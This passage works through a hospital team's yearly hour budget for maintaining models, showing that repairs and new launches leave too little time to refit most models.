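The 402 hours for repairs are the most likely to run out. If a real fault occurs every 50 days, as in the earlier example, and takes 20 hours to fix, repairs use about 146 hours a year. The remaining 256 hours would cover 16 refits at 16 hours each, so most of the models would not be refitted that year, even if the team spent no time answering questions.

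The plan also assumes that the hospital launches no new models. A model that needs three hours a week takes 156 hours in its first year. Two new models would leave the team 90 hours for all repairs and refits, and a third would put it over its limit.
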